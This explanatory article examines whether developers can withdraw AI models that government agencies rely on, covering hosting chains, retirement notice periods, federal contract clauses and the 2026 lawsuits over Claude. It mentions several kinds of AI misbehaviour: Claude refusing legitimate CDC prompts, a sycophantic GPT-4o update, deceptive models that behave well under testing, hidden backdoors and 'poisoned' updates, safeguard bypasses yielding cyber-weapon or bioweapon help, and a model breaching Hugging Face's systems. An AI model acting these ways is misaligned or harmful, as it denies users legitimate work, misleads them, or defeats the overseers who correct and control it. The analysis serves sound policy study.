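# Can a developer withdraw an AI model once government systems depend on it?

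## What withdrawing a model means, and who has to act

An AI model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Withdrawing a model means ending its use after customers have begun to rely on it. AI companies regularly do this with old versions, a process called retirement. They announce a date, customers move to a newer model during the notice period (the deprecation stage), and the company takes the old model offline on that date.

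Withdrawing a model is harder when the customer is a government, especially its armed forces. They may run the model on networks the developer cannot see, inside software another company wrote, and for work that cannot stop while someone finds a substitute.

How hard it is to withdraw a model also depends on who wants it withdrawn. In a safety recall, the developer tries to remove a model it has found dangerous or defective, and the customer may resist. A government can also issue a removal order telling its own agencies or contractors to stop using a product, as the US government did with Anthropic's Claude in 2026. The supplier may resist such an order. Withdrawal is often confused with what defense engineers call obsolescence, in which the maker discontinues a product but customers keep using it, which can last for decades.

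### The chain from developer to agency

Four parties are usually involved in bringing a model into government use. The developer trains the model and controls the original weights. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, runs the model on its own computers and sells access over a network. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. An integrator builds the model into a larger product, and the agency buys that product for its staff to use.

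In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir announced a chain of this kind. Palantir would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies inside its platform, running on Amazon's cloud. Suppose an analyst on such a platform asks which of last night's reports mention a certain port. The integrator's software checks which reports the analyst may see, collects them, adds instructions written for this model, and sends all of this to the host's machines. The platform then displays the model's answer or feeds it into the next step, perhaps a draft briefing, and the analyst need not know whose model produced it.

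Each party controls part of a withdrawal. The host can make its servers refuse requests. The integrator can switch the platform to a different model. The agency can tell its staff to stop using the model, and only the agency can decide whether a substitute is good enough for the mission. The developer knows most about the model's faults but may have no contract with the unit that depends on the model, and its control over downstream use depends on where the weights are stored.

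### Approvals and classified networks

Before a US federal system can run, a senior official must review the evidence on its security and formally accept the remaining risk. This approval is called an authorization to operate. It covers one system in a specific configuration, so a major change can require another review. Replacing the system's central AI model may count as a major change.

The Defense Department also sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, on a scale of impact levels:

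- Level 2 covers information that the department has cleared for the public, along with some low-sensitivity material.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled records.
- Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including that of unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The Palantir environment in the 2024 announcement held approval at this level.

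Top Secret work runs in separate environments outside the scale. Secret data travels on SIPRNet and Top Secret data on JWICS, both of which are separate from the public internet. Files enter these networks through controlled gateways or on media that security staff have checked. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks.

If a developer withdraws a model from a Secret network, an agency using it there needs a substitute on the same network. A rival model that the public can already use may have no approved copy there, in which case the agency cannot just switch to it.

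### Five states that people call withdrawal

A statement that a company has "pulled" a model can describe any of five conditions.

| State | What has happened | What can continue | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to new customers | The seller takes no new orders | All existing use | Developer or host |
| Unsupported | The developer no longer repairs faults or answers questions | All existing use, faults included | Nobody; the developer only stops work |
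| Access switched off | The servers refuse requests to the model | Copies running on other machines | Whoever runs the servers |
| All copies deleted | Every holder has erased the weights, with backups and specially retrained versions | Code, documents and decisions the model already produced | Every holder of a copy |
| Everything built on the model replaced | Each task that relied on the model has moved to another model, other software or staff | Use by other customers | Integrator and agency |

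These actions can happen in different orders, and one can happen without the others. In an orderly retirement, the replacement is in place before the model is switched off, so users notice little. In an urgent recall, the switch-off comes first, and until a replacement is ready, the work either stops or people have to do it. An agency under a removal order can replace everything it built on the model while everyone else continues to use the model and the developer keeps every copy.

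### Why withdrawal is a safety measure

Developers test their models before release, but the tests miss some problems. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early, full case for preparing to act after release. It starts from the premise that testing tools are immature and that nobody can try every use of a general-purpose model. Some failures appear only when the model meets other systems or determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. A model can also become more dangerous after release with its weights unchanged, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools that extend what it can do.

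Reactors, stock exchanges and elevators have emergency stops for similar reasons. For AI, the paper proposes a more graduated set of "deployment corrections" in five groups. A developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can also cap how often anyone uses the model, remove features or filter outputs, and forbid high-stakes applications. The fifth group, shutdown, is the last resort and takes four forms: taking the model off the market (along with earlier versions, if they may share the fault), cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its associated systems, and barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

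Of the five states, market removal and powering off correspond to switching off access, and destruction corresponds to deletion. None of the four replaces what customers have built. O'Brien and colleagues address this with fallbacks, which are less capable systems or human operators that customers prepare in advance. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, attackers practice on a leaked rival model, learn to defeat the filters on a hosted one, and get instructions from it for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It helps safety-critical users switch to their fallbacks, then shuts off access for everyone.

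The paper acknowledges that shutting down a model can break customers' applications, cause deaths in some industries, and send customers to a less careful competitor. The real shutdowns it cites were easy because they came before anyone had built much on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. A model that has spent two years inside a military platform would be harder to withdraw. The follow-up paper *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that new integrations and uses may introduce risks after release. If so, embedding a model in more systems makes it both harder to withdraw and more likely to develop late-appearing faults, and an agency cannot treat long service as proof that the model will never need a recall.

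An important limit for governments is that the 2023 proposals assume the developer or another upstream party still controls access. They treat access restrictions as largely unenforceable for models whose weights anyone can download, and they advise developers to take particular care where a partner holds the weights.

### Which fault calls for which state

A recall does not always need all five states, and requiring more than necessary can cause further harm. Four kinds of fault show how much the requirements vary.

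If a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, such as giving effective help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the urgent step is to switch off access for people the developer cannot vouch for, because the danger comes from whoever can use it. A vetted agency might keep the model under tighter limits, provided its accounts are secure. Copies that outsiders could reach need to be deleted. Replacing the agency's applications does little to reduce this danger.

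**Hidden backdoor.** This is the most demanding case. Someone has trained the model to misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger. Filters offer weak protection because the defenders may not know the trigger. Access has to end everywhere, including on isolated networks, where an adversary could plant the trigger in a document that the system will later read. Every copy must be deleted, including retrained versions, because retraining may leave the backdoor in place. A forgotten copy does more damage here than in any other case. The agency must also replace what it built on the model and inspect what the model produced, especially software.

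An unreliable model, such as one that misreads certain reports or invents sources, is dangerous in some tasks and tolerable in others. The agency needs to replace it in the tasks where errors matter. The developer can keep access on until the substitute works, because switching the model off immediately could do more harm than the fault.

If someone steals a model's weights, nothing the developer switches off will affect the stolen copy. Deleting the legitimate copies only prevents another theft. The theft can still justify replacing the model, because an adversary with the weights can privately rehearse attacks on the same model the agency uses.

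### What developers have promised

Anthropic once explicitly promised to withdraw models. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in May 2025 and covered cases where a model needed stronger protections, known as ASL-3, that the company could not put in place immediately. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or handing a subject over to a weaker model. If those could not contain the risk, it would "de-deploy the model" and substitute a less capable one. If the weakness was in the security of the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic expected that such steps would rarely be necessary, but it also committed to rehearsing responses to incidents, such as restricting access in a safety emergency.

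Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8 of that year, contains no pledge to withdraw a deployed model. The company promises to delay development and deployment either when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it does not yet match. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic (2026) also said in an April note on the policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. An agency reading version 2.2 could see what kind of finding would lead Anthropic to withdraw a model, but under version 3.4 that depends on the company's judgment at the time.

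Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This argument has some force against withdrawing a model for a capability that rival models share, because customers will move to the rivals. It has much less force against recalling a model for its own defect, because an agency that moves from a backdoored model to a sound one is safer, whoever made the sound one. In the same policy, Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned models to arise first inside AI companies and says it may later apply to systems deployed in government, where a recall would be hardest to carry out.

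OpenAI's commitments mostly cover the period before release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If evidence later suggests that the safeguards are failing, OpenAI commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether they suffice, but not to removing the model. That version also lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of continuous adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, provides for response teams that "take action to mitigate and contain incidents", but its section on incident response leaves the choice of action open. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face,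 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What governments ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, addresses both the operators and the developers of AI systems. Item *MANAGE-2.4* of its AI Risk Management Framework calls for working mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results do not fit their intended use. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), summarizes the accompanying advice as having protocols, resources and metrics ready for that decision, for components as well as whole systems. A model inside an analysis platform is such a component, so an agency following the advice would plan to bypass the model without losing the platform. But NIST describes these suggestions as voluntary, and it is revising the framework.

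Article 3 of the EU AI Act gives "withdrawal" and "recall" binding definitions that are narrower than everyday usage. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Recall means getting a system that users already have back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. An EU withdrawal on its own therefore resembles closing a model to new customers, while an EU recall can include switching it off for existing ones. Neither definition mentions replacing what customers have built. Returning a product to its provider also makes more sense for a faulty machine than for a file, because sending back one copy leaves any others in place.

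These definitions do not apply to the most sensitive government uses. Article 2, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a public database of AI laws, applies the Act to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its third paragraph excludes AI systems to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sells the same product to hospitals and an army, the Act still covers the company for the product it markets, but it does not cover the army's use. A recall under the Act could require the hospitals to stop using the product, but any obligation on the army would have to come from its contracts or its own government's orders.

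## What the developer can still switch off

A developer's power to stop a model depends mainly on who runs the computers that hold the weights. The developer may have a contractual right to end a service, but if another organization runs the machines, that organization has to carry out the decision. Government customers get AI models in seven main ways, listed here from the most developer control to the least.

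| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the model | Who sees its use | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer, within its privacy terms | The service continues |
| Commercial cloud | Cloud host | Host, at the developer's request or on its own decision | Customer, and the host to a limited extent | The model runs until the host's end date |
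| Government cloud region | Cloud host, in separate data centers | Host | Agency, and the host to a limited extent | The model runs until that region's end date |
| Classified cloud | Host or contractor, on a separate network | Host, contractor or agency | Agency and its contractors | The same version keeps running |
| Integrator's platform | Usually the host underneath the platform | Integrator, by switching models; also the host | Integrator and agency | The platform keeps using the model |
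| Government hardware | Agency | Agency | Agency | The model runs as long as the hardware does |
| Openly published weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Each holder, for its own copy only | Each holder | Every copy keeps running |

### Where control passes to someone else

A developer can stop a model on its own service by setting its servers to refuse requests for it. Because the developer can see the traffic, it can also take smaller steps, such as blocking one account or filtering one subject. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a model served this way never leave the company's servers. The customer therefore has no copy to return or erase.

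The developer loses much of this control once a cloud company hosts the model, even for ordinary commercial customers. Amazon Bedrock, for example, rents out models from several developers. Amazon copies each model into accounts that only its Bedrock staff can enter. The developer cannot read customers' prompts or the model's answers there, and has to ask Amazon to stop the model. Microsoft likewise runs OpenAI's models inside its Azure cloud and does not pass requests on to OpenAI's own service. A host has good reasons to cooperate, since it wants the developer's next model and does not want to sell a dangerous one. Still, a model that the developer has switched off on its own site stays available to Bedrock or Azure customers until the host stops it too.

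Amazon and Microsoft also run separate regions for government customers, AWS GovCloud and Azure Government. Control is divided there as it is in the commercial cloud, but an agency has fewer substitutes to choose from because some models never get security approval for these regions.

In a classified cloud, the host or a contractor copies the model onto the separate network, and someone with access to that network has to carry out anything the developer wants done there. The developer can send a warning and explain the fault, but it cannot check whether anyone has acted on the warning.

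An integrator's platform may run on any of these clouds, and the integrator can switch it to another model. The integrator also stands between the developer and the users. An analyst who notices strange answers will probably report them to the integrator, and the developer may hear about the problem late or not at all.

Some agencies run models on their own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at several US national laboratories. To withdraw a model from a machine like this, the developer has to ask the owner to erase the model file and its backups, and trust that this has been done.

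A developer that openly publishes a model's weights can't switch off the copies others have downloaded. Meta made its Llama models available to US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. It could take down its download page or change the license for future versions, but an agency that already has the file can keep running the model without contacting Meta.

If nobody acts, a hosted model will eventually disappear, because hosts retire old models to free hardware for newer ones. A model on government hardware, at the other end of the table, will keep running.

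### How fast a hosted model can go

Developers and hosts promise their customers a minimum notice before an ordinary retirement:

- Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after that date.
- OpenAI sets a separate shutdown date for each model. In 2025 it gave users of its GPT-4.5 preview three months, while users of GPT-4-32k, an older model that could read long documents, had a year.
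- Microsoft gives Azure customers at least 60 days for a model in general release and 30 days for a preview version. Azure Government has retirement dates of its own.
- Amazon gives Bedrock customers at least six months between labeling a model "legacy" and ending access to it.

These periods differ, so a developer can retire a model from its own service months before a cloud host does. An agency that buys through an integrator might not see the notice. On Azure, a customer can allow or block automatic upgrades to the newer version. If it blocks them and hasn't switched by the retirement date, its software stops getting answers. Allowing them avoids that problem but may require a new security review.

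A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it can bring a retired model back. That is reassuring for a customer that has lost an important tool, but less reassuring if the company retired the model because it was dangerous.

Nothing technical forces a host to wait 60 days before withdrawing a model. In the quickest recent example, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. Citing national security, the department ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, and Rozenshtein reports that it pulled both models for everyone within hours.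 The government acted as a regulator in this case, and it reached every user through its order to the developer. The case shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but both models were new, so customers had had little time to build anything on them.

The government and the company disagreed about whether the fault justified any of this. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Even when a model can be switched off quickly, people may disagree about whether it should be, and in an emergency they may have only hours to argue.

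OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows the more usual pace when a developer finds the fault itself. The company finished releasing the update to the model, which then powered ChatGPT, on April 25. The updated version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had a substitute ready that users already knew, but a government agency whose model fails will often have none.

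Removing the whole model proved harder to sustain. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without a notice period. Users objected strongly, many because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, it said, only about 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, and developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI reversed the first removal because customers complained, and the military is a much more powerful customer than ChatGPT's subscribers.

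A cloud host can also cut off only some of a military customer's services. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The ministry's other Microsoft services continued.

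About seven weeks passed between the report and the announcement. Microsoft first had to establish what the customer was doing, which was harder than switching off the accounts. It said it had relied on its own business records, such as emails and financial statements, because its privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's data. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the first article. So a customer that has time to move its work elsewhere can continue the activity after a host disables its accounts. If the customer has its own copy of the model's weights, it doesn't need a host at all.

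### What two courts learned about Claude

Outsiders cannot see what happens on a classified network, so the best public evidence about a developer's power there comes from two lawsuits over Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It helped Anthropic's case to show that it had little control over a model after delivery, while the government had reason to argue the opposite.

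Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that Anthropic's role in the deployment ends once it supplies a model to the department or to a prime contractor. The delivered model is static, meaning it does not change by itself as people use it. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the department's prompts.

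The department used a version called Claude Gov. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behavior. The two bans at the center of the dispute were therefore only contractual. The department's platform partners had agreed to them, but Anthropic had no direct way to find out if someone in the military broke them and no technical way to prevent it.

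To change a model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, because it cannot send out a small repair as a maker of ordinary software would. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement for security and run their own evaluations, comparing its responses to realistic prompts with responses from earlier models and from people. Anthropic answers questions during this process but does not conduct or supervise it. The department approves the new model for operational use only after these tests.

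Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The declaration would be weak evidence by itself, because a company accused of holding a secret switch would deny it whether or not it had one. But the government did not contest Anthropic's account, and the department and its contractors, who run the systems, were in the best position to point to a remote connection. The evidence against remote access is therefore fairly strong. The evidence is weaker on what a developer could hide inside a model before delivery, because nobody examined the inside of a model to check.

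The government had initially warned about this kind of remote access. In a memo of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior during combat operations. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that the incident left "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the later appeal ruling. Judge Lin noted that Michael had identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the operation from using Claude, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department the company had no objection.

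On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But in his next declaration, on March 24, he left out the shutdown and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer ruling, the government's lawyers had told the court that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version, one it had secretly trained to misbehave.

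Judge Lin was unconvinced, partly because this fear was not specific to Anthropic. She wrote that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department also tested each version, and it did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a problem.

Her reasoning is a sound answer to the charge against Anthropic, but it may understate the risks of the technology in general. Tests can miss a hidden backdoor, so they do not rule out sabotage by a model's maker or by someone who has infiltrated the maker. The department had a real technical worry but very little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

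Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington hearing the challenge under the other law, the same things about access. In April, Axios reported the company's argument that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". The judges asked the parties whether Anthropic could influence a model before delivery or through updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the oral argument, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

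In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, with Katsas and Rao forming the majority. Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which he wrote had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users had requested. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In response to the point that Anthropic has no kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The department's continuing need for new models, and Anthropic's control over how they behaved, were enough for the majority to rule without finding a remote off switch.

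The California record contains one refusal of the kind Katsas had in mind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the CDC to make the model suit the agency's purposes. Judge Lin saw nothing malicious in this and no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. But even a well-meant refusal could do as much harm to a military operation as a deliberate one if it came at the wrong moment.

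The courts also applied different definitions. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive, and said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. Both rulings are therefore compatible with the same technical facts, which are that Anthropic cannot reach a delivered copy but does influence how that copy will behave.

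Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that the supplier replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

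The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, criticized Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That objection applies even to a developer with no technical access, because a commander who expects a dispute over terms may hesitate to rely on the product.

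On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change the legal significance of Anthropic's influence over its models, but probably not the findings about access, which the government no longer disputes.

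### Stopping, refusing and shaping

The lawsuits conflated three powers that have very different effects on a withdrawal. One is the power to stop a running copy, which Anthropic does not have on the military systems in the court record. Lacking this power helped the company against the charge of sabotage, but it would hinder a safety recall. If Anthropic discovered that a delivered version of Claude contained a backdoor, it could warn the department and its contractors and give them the evidence. But every copy would keep working until someone at the department or a contractor switched it off, and Anthropic could not check that they had found them all.

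A developer can also withhold the next version, since each new model is a separate delivery. The agency then keeps its current model, without improvements or repairs. In a fast-moving field this puts real pressure on the agency, because its model will fall behind those that rivals and adversaries use. But the pressure takes months to build, and an agency satisfied with its old model can ignore it. In a recall, refusal can work against the developer, because the repaired model is itself a new version and withholding it leaves the agency with the faulty one. If the developer delivers the repaired model, the department still has to test and approve it before it can retire the old one.

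Finally, a developer shapes a model's behavior through training before delivery. This is the only one of the three powers that works on an isolated network, because the learned tendencies are stored in the model file. Training can make a model less likely to help with a bioweapon years after the developer has lost contact with it. But the developer has to foresee the problem, because once it has handed over the weights, it cannot add a refusal or remove one that turns out to obstruct legitimate work. Training is also imprecise. The D.C. Circuit could point to tasks that Claude had declined, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two specific bans.

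The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might turn Claude off in the middle of an operation, which the company cannot do. Its later claim was about shaping the model, which every developer does and no customer can fully inspect. The D.C. Circuit majority combined shaping with the department's need for future versions. A developer that wants to withdraw a model for safety reasons can still shape its models and withhold new versions, but neither power removes the copy that is already running.

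### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own Pentagon agreement at the end of February 2026. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). It would run its own "safety stack", the software that screens what goes into a model and what comes out. Its employees with security clearances would stay involved, and the company said it could run and update its classifiers, programs that recognize forbidden kinds of requests.

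The main difference is whether the developer's own staff and software stay with the model after delivery. Cloud hosting alone doesn't explain it, because the department also reached Claude through cloud providers and partner platforms. If OpenAI's staff and software stay with the model, the company can learn of some misuse that Anthropic could not see. It can also change what the system will answer by updating a classifier, without training a new model. In a safety emergency, OpenAI could block one dangerous subject across the department within hours and leave the rest of the service running. Keeping models off field devices would also help, because there would be fewer places to search for copies.

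The arrangement leaves OpenAI less certain of a full shutdown. In answer to a question about what it would do if the government broke the terms, the company pointed to its right to end the contract, but ending the contract would not by itself shut the model down. If another company administers the machines, OpenAI still needs that company to act, and if the network is classified, OpenAI's cleared staff can work there only as long as the government lets them. In a leaked internal memo, which Judge Lin describes in her order, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after losing the department's business, so his judgment should carry somewhat less weight. But his doubt is reasonable, because screening software can miss misuse that looks like ordinary work, and a determined customer may find a way around it.

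Giving a developer this much live control also creates a legal tension. The D.C. Circuit majority counted restrictions that Anthropic had fixed in advance as a possible way to "deny" the department the use of a product. A classifier that OpenAI can update at any time would seem to fit that description at least as well. The department accepted OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI accepted its terms on lawful use, so neither has had a reason to raise the point. In a dispute, the government could cite the features that would let OpenAI quickly withdraw a model for safety reasons as evidence that the company is a supply chain risk.

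## Whether the supplier is allowed to stop

A developer may be able to switch a model off but have signed a contract that forbids it. In ordinary times, no US law requires a developer to sell AI to the government. But once a developer has signed a contract, the government can leave it much more easily than the developer can. How easily the developer can leave depends on what kind of agreement it signed, whether it signed with the government or with another business, and how much of the term is left.

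### Who can end a federal contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook whose standard clauses agencies put into their contracts. Its termination clauses let the government end a contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The agency pays for the work done so far and the reasonable costs of the termination, but not for the contractor's expected profit on the remaining work. The government can also pause work, usually for up to 90 days under the standard stop-work clause. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in March 2026, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

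The contractor has no matching right to end the contract. If it thinks the agency has broken the contract, it submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. On a large claim, the officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for a decision. The contractor then has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the case can take years. Under the standard disputes clause, the contractor has to keep performing until the dispute is resolved.

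If a developer believes an agency is using its model for something the contract forbids, it files a claim under the disputes clause and keeps supplying the model, possibly for the use it objects to. On its own commercial service, the developer might suspend the account that day.

A contractor can be freed from its duties if the government seriously breaches the contract, such as by failing to pay for a long time, or changes the work so much that it no longer resembles what the parties agreed. But if the contractor stops on these grounds and a judge later disagrees, the agency can treat the stoppage as a default and charge the contractor the extra cost of buying a replacement. The default also counts against the company when it next bids for government work. Defense contracts can include a broader version of the disputes clause that further limits when the contractor may stop.

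These penalties are mostly financial. When a contractor stops performing, the government usually buys elsewhere and tries to recover its costs from the contractor, because courts rarely order a contractor to perform. A developer that still controls the servers can therefore stop supplying the model in breach of contract if it is willing to accept the penalties and defend its decision afterwards.

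### How long the government can hold a supplier

A contract's end date may not be when the supplier can leave, because several FAR clauses let the government extend the work. The FAR is also being rewritten. By the end of September 2025, the government had released replacement text for all 53 of its parts, which each agency adopts part by part, as the legal blog Inside Government Contracts reported. The exact wording therefore depends on the agency and the date of the contract. The long-standing clauses allow these periods:

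| Clause | What the government can require | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes (52.233-1, with a shorter version for commercial products) | Continued performance during a disagreement | Until the final decision, including appeals |
| Option to extend the term (52.217-9) | Further contract periods on terms agreed at the start | As the contract states; often five years in total, though IT contracts can run longer |
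| Option to extend services (52.217-8) | More of the same services at the contract's rates | Up to six months in total |
| Continuity of services (52.237-3) | Help in handing the work to a successor | Up to 90 days after the contract expires |

The government alone decides whether to use an option. A developer that signs for one year with four option years has in effect offered five years of service. If the contract also contains the last two clauses, the government could ask for another six months of service and then 90 days of handover help. An agency that buys an ordinary software subscription may have left those clauses out.

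A software company's standard license terms often conflict with federal law, and agencies generally accept them only where they don't. An agency's promise to cover the company's legal losses without limit, for example, is unenforceable because the agency cannot commit money that Congress has not provided. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies use, also has a clause on commercial supplier agreements that bars a supplier from cutting off the government's license on its own authority unless the contract allows it. If the supplier thinks the agency has broken the license, it has to use the federal disputes process while it continues to perform. A ban on a certain use can therefore be valid even when the developer cannot enforce it in the usual way, by suspending the customer.

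None of this necessarily applies to an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of deal that falls outside the FAR and that the Defense Department often uses for prototypes. The department used one for its $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. Under such an agreement, a developer has to keep working during a dispute only if the agreement requires it, so the developer can try to negotiate a right to stop, and the department can try to negotiate a stronger guarantee of supply than the FAR would give it.

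### When the developer is only a subcontractor

Claude Gov reached the Defense Department through partner platforms. For work supplied this way, a developer may have a contract with the integrator or cloud host but not with the government. Without that direct contractual relationship, which lawyers call privity, a contracting officer can't exercise an option against the developer or hold it in default. The developer also can't bring its own claim against the agency and has to ask the integrator to bring one for it.

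When a developer supplies its model through an integrator, its freedom to leave depends on what it promised the integrator. For example, an integrator might owe an agency three years of a working analysis platform while the developer can leave on 90 days' notice. If the developer lawfully left, the integrator would still owe the platform and would have to find another model at its own expense. Integrators try to avoid this by copying federal terms into their subcontracts, a practice called flowdown. A developer that has agreed to keep working during disputes between the government and the integrator may be no freer to stop than the integrator is.

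A developer's model can also be used for a military system without a subcontract. In the litigation over Claude, the Justice Department told the court that the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic applied only where the company was a formal subcontractor on a specific defense effort. A contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account by the law firm Wiley. Under such a license, the developer owes the government very little, but it may not know that the government depends on it.

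### The "any lawful use" memorandum

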